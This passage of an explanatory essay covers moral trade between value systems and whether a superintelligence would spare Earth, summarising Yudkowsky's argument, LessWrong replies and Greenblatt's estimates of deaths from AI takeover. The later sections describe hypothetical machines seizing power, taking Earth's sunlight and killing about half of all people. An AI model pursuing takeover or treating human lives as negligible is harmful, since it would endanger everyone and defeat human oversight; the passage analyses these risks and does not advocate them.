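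The rule costs a converter less than it might seem. By Wright's rule for a computer that already surrounds the Sun, an eighth of the matter supports about 59% of the computation that all of it would. (If the civilisation needs the matter for memory, it loses the full seven eighths.)

But a limit on quantity doesn't protect any particular place. Elvis and Milligan expect unique sites to need stronger protection, and they leave open how much of the Earth's own resources people should use. They also accept that people could set the rule aside once growth was no longer exponential or could be reliably stopped. The rule is therefore a way to restrain a growing economy, and it gives no reason to keep seven eighths of the solar system forever.

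### Bargains between value systems

People who want different things can often do better by trading than by splitting everything evenly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a small example of what they call moral trade. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better. On the largest scale, most people might want a familiar sort of utopia while a few total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, each gets almost everything it wanted.

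Two groups can sometimes also share the same resources. Suppose a hedonist and someone who values only wisdom each own half of a region. If they work separately, each gets 50% of what the whole region could have given them. If they instead fill the whole region with minds that are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%. The shared design is worth choosing whenever it gives both of them more than 50%.

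Two groups that each want as much as possible of one exact thing may have no design that suits both. A mind built for the most intense pleasure might differ greatly from one built for easily satisfied desires, so matter used for one would be nearly worthless to the group that wants the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that similar values can make this worse, since two people who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. By the same logic, a converter can strike a much better bargain with someone who wants the Earth left alone than with a rival converter.

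Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of what he owns. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. Carrying out even a few threats could spoil an otherwise excellent future. If 1% of resources went into producing suffering, and that suffering outweighed the happiness that a hundred times the resources could produce, it would cancel all the good from the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept a law against such threats or that it would last.

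Trade also fails if too few people hold power, because there may then be no one to represent the values worth bargaining for. A majority can do similar damage by banning things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. According to Forethought, the outcome of any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without a deal. People who want to keep the Earth can offer to cooperate and threaten to resist, but this helps them only while the other side needs their cooperation or fears their resistance.

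### Sparing the Earth a little sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2024, argues that a superintelligent machine would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of other energy and matter, as some people hope. If the machine built a Dyson sphere and left a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would lose less than a billionth of the energy it could collect. By Yudkowsky's calculation, that is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't send you the money without a reason.

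Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for the sunlight. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In his example, two countries that make hot dogs and buns cut their combined labour from 76 hours to 70 by trading. But this assumes that both countries keep their land and go on existing. If people could use the Earth's sunlight to produce goods worth 1 to the machine, and the machine could use the same light to produce goods worth 1,000, the machine would gain more by taking the light than by any trade. Comparative advantage didn't save the many horses that were slaughtered after cars left them unable to earn the cost of their hay.

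Yudkowsky stresses that the conclusion applies only to a machine that doesn't care about us at all. He adds that if a machine did care, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Many readers of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted this but thought it missed a better argument. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had suggested that a superintelligence might care about people slightly, which could be enough when leaving Earth its sunlight would take so little of its resources. In one commenter's alternative analogy, you founded a company that made $77 a year, Arnault seized it and built it into one that makes $170 billion, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter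 thought he might well agree, because you are asking to keep something you already had. Another commenter estimated that Arnault has given about 0.1% of his wealth to charity, which is far more than a billionth.

The fullest of these replies is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would reduce the resources a machine could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Most of that loss would come from delaying its industry, probably by less than a month, to keep the planet habitable. Ord's figures for receding galaxies support this, since a month's delay puts only about one part in 60 billion of them out of reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that machines that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from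 someone else who cares, such as an alien civilisation.

Slight concern for people would not be enough to save them if the machine were very impatient, if several machines were racing one another for resources, or if saving people were such a low priority that it never got done. Machines might also kill people while taking over, for reasons other than Earth's resources. Even though a reserve for people would take few resources, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He says these numbers are rough.

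Some of the LessWrong commenters worried about what a machine's slight concern for people would mean in practice. A machine willing to pay a dollar to save you will let you die if a habitat costs two. It might also care about something only loosely connected with people, and prefer a simplified imitation that took fewer resources to run. One commenter asked why a machine that devoted a trillionth of its resources to respecting weaker beings couldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying the suffering of its enemies. If keeping the Earth takes almost none of a machine's resources, then very weak preferences will decide what happens to it, and some of those preferences may be unkind.

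Waste heat also makes the builders' indifference more dangerous, even if they leave a gap in the Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach the Earth. Collectors between the Earth and the Sun would have to get rid of all the energy they caught, and if they radiated it evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much heat from them as it now receives from the Sun. Adding direct sunlight through a gap would roughly double the energy reaching the planet and make it something like 50°C hotter. The builders could prevent this by directing their waste heat elsewhere, or by putting a screen near the Earth that blocked the heat and let the sunlight through. Either would take a small share of the resources of a civilisation that can surround a star, but somebody would have to plan it for the Earth's sake and keep it working as long as the collectors remained.
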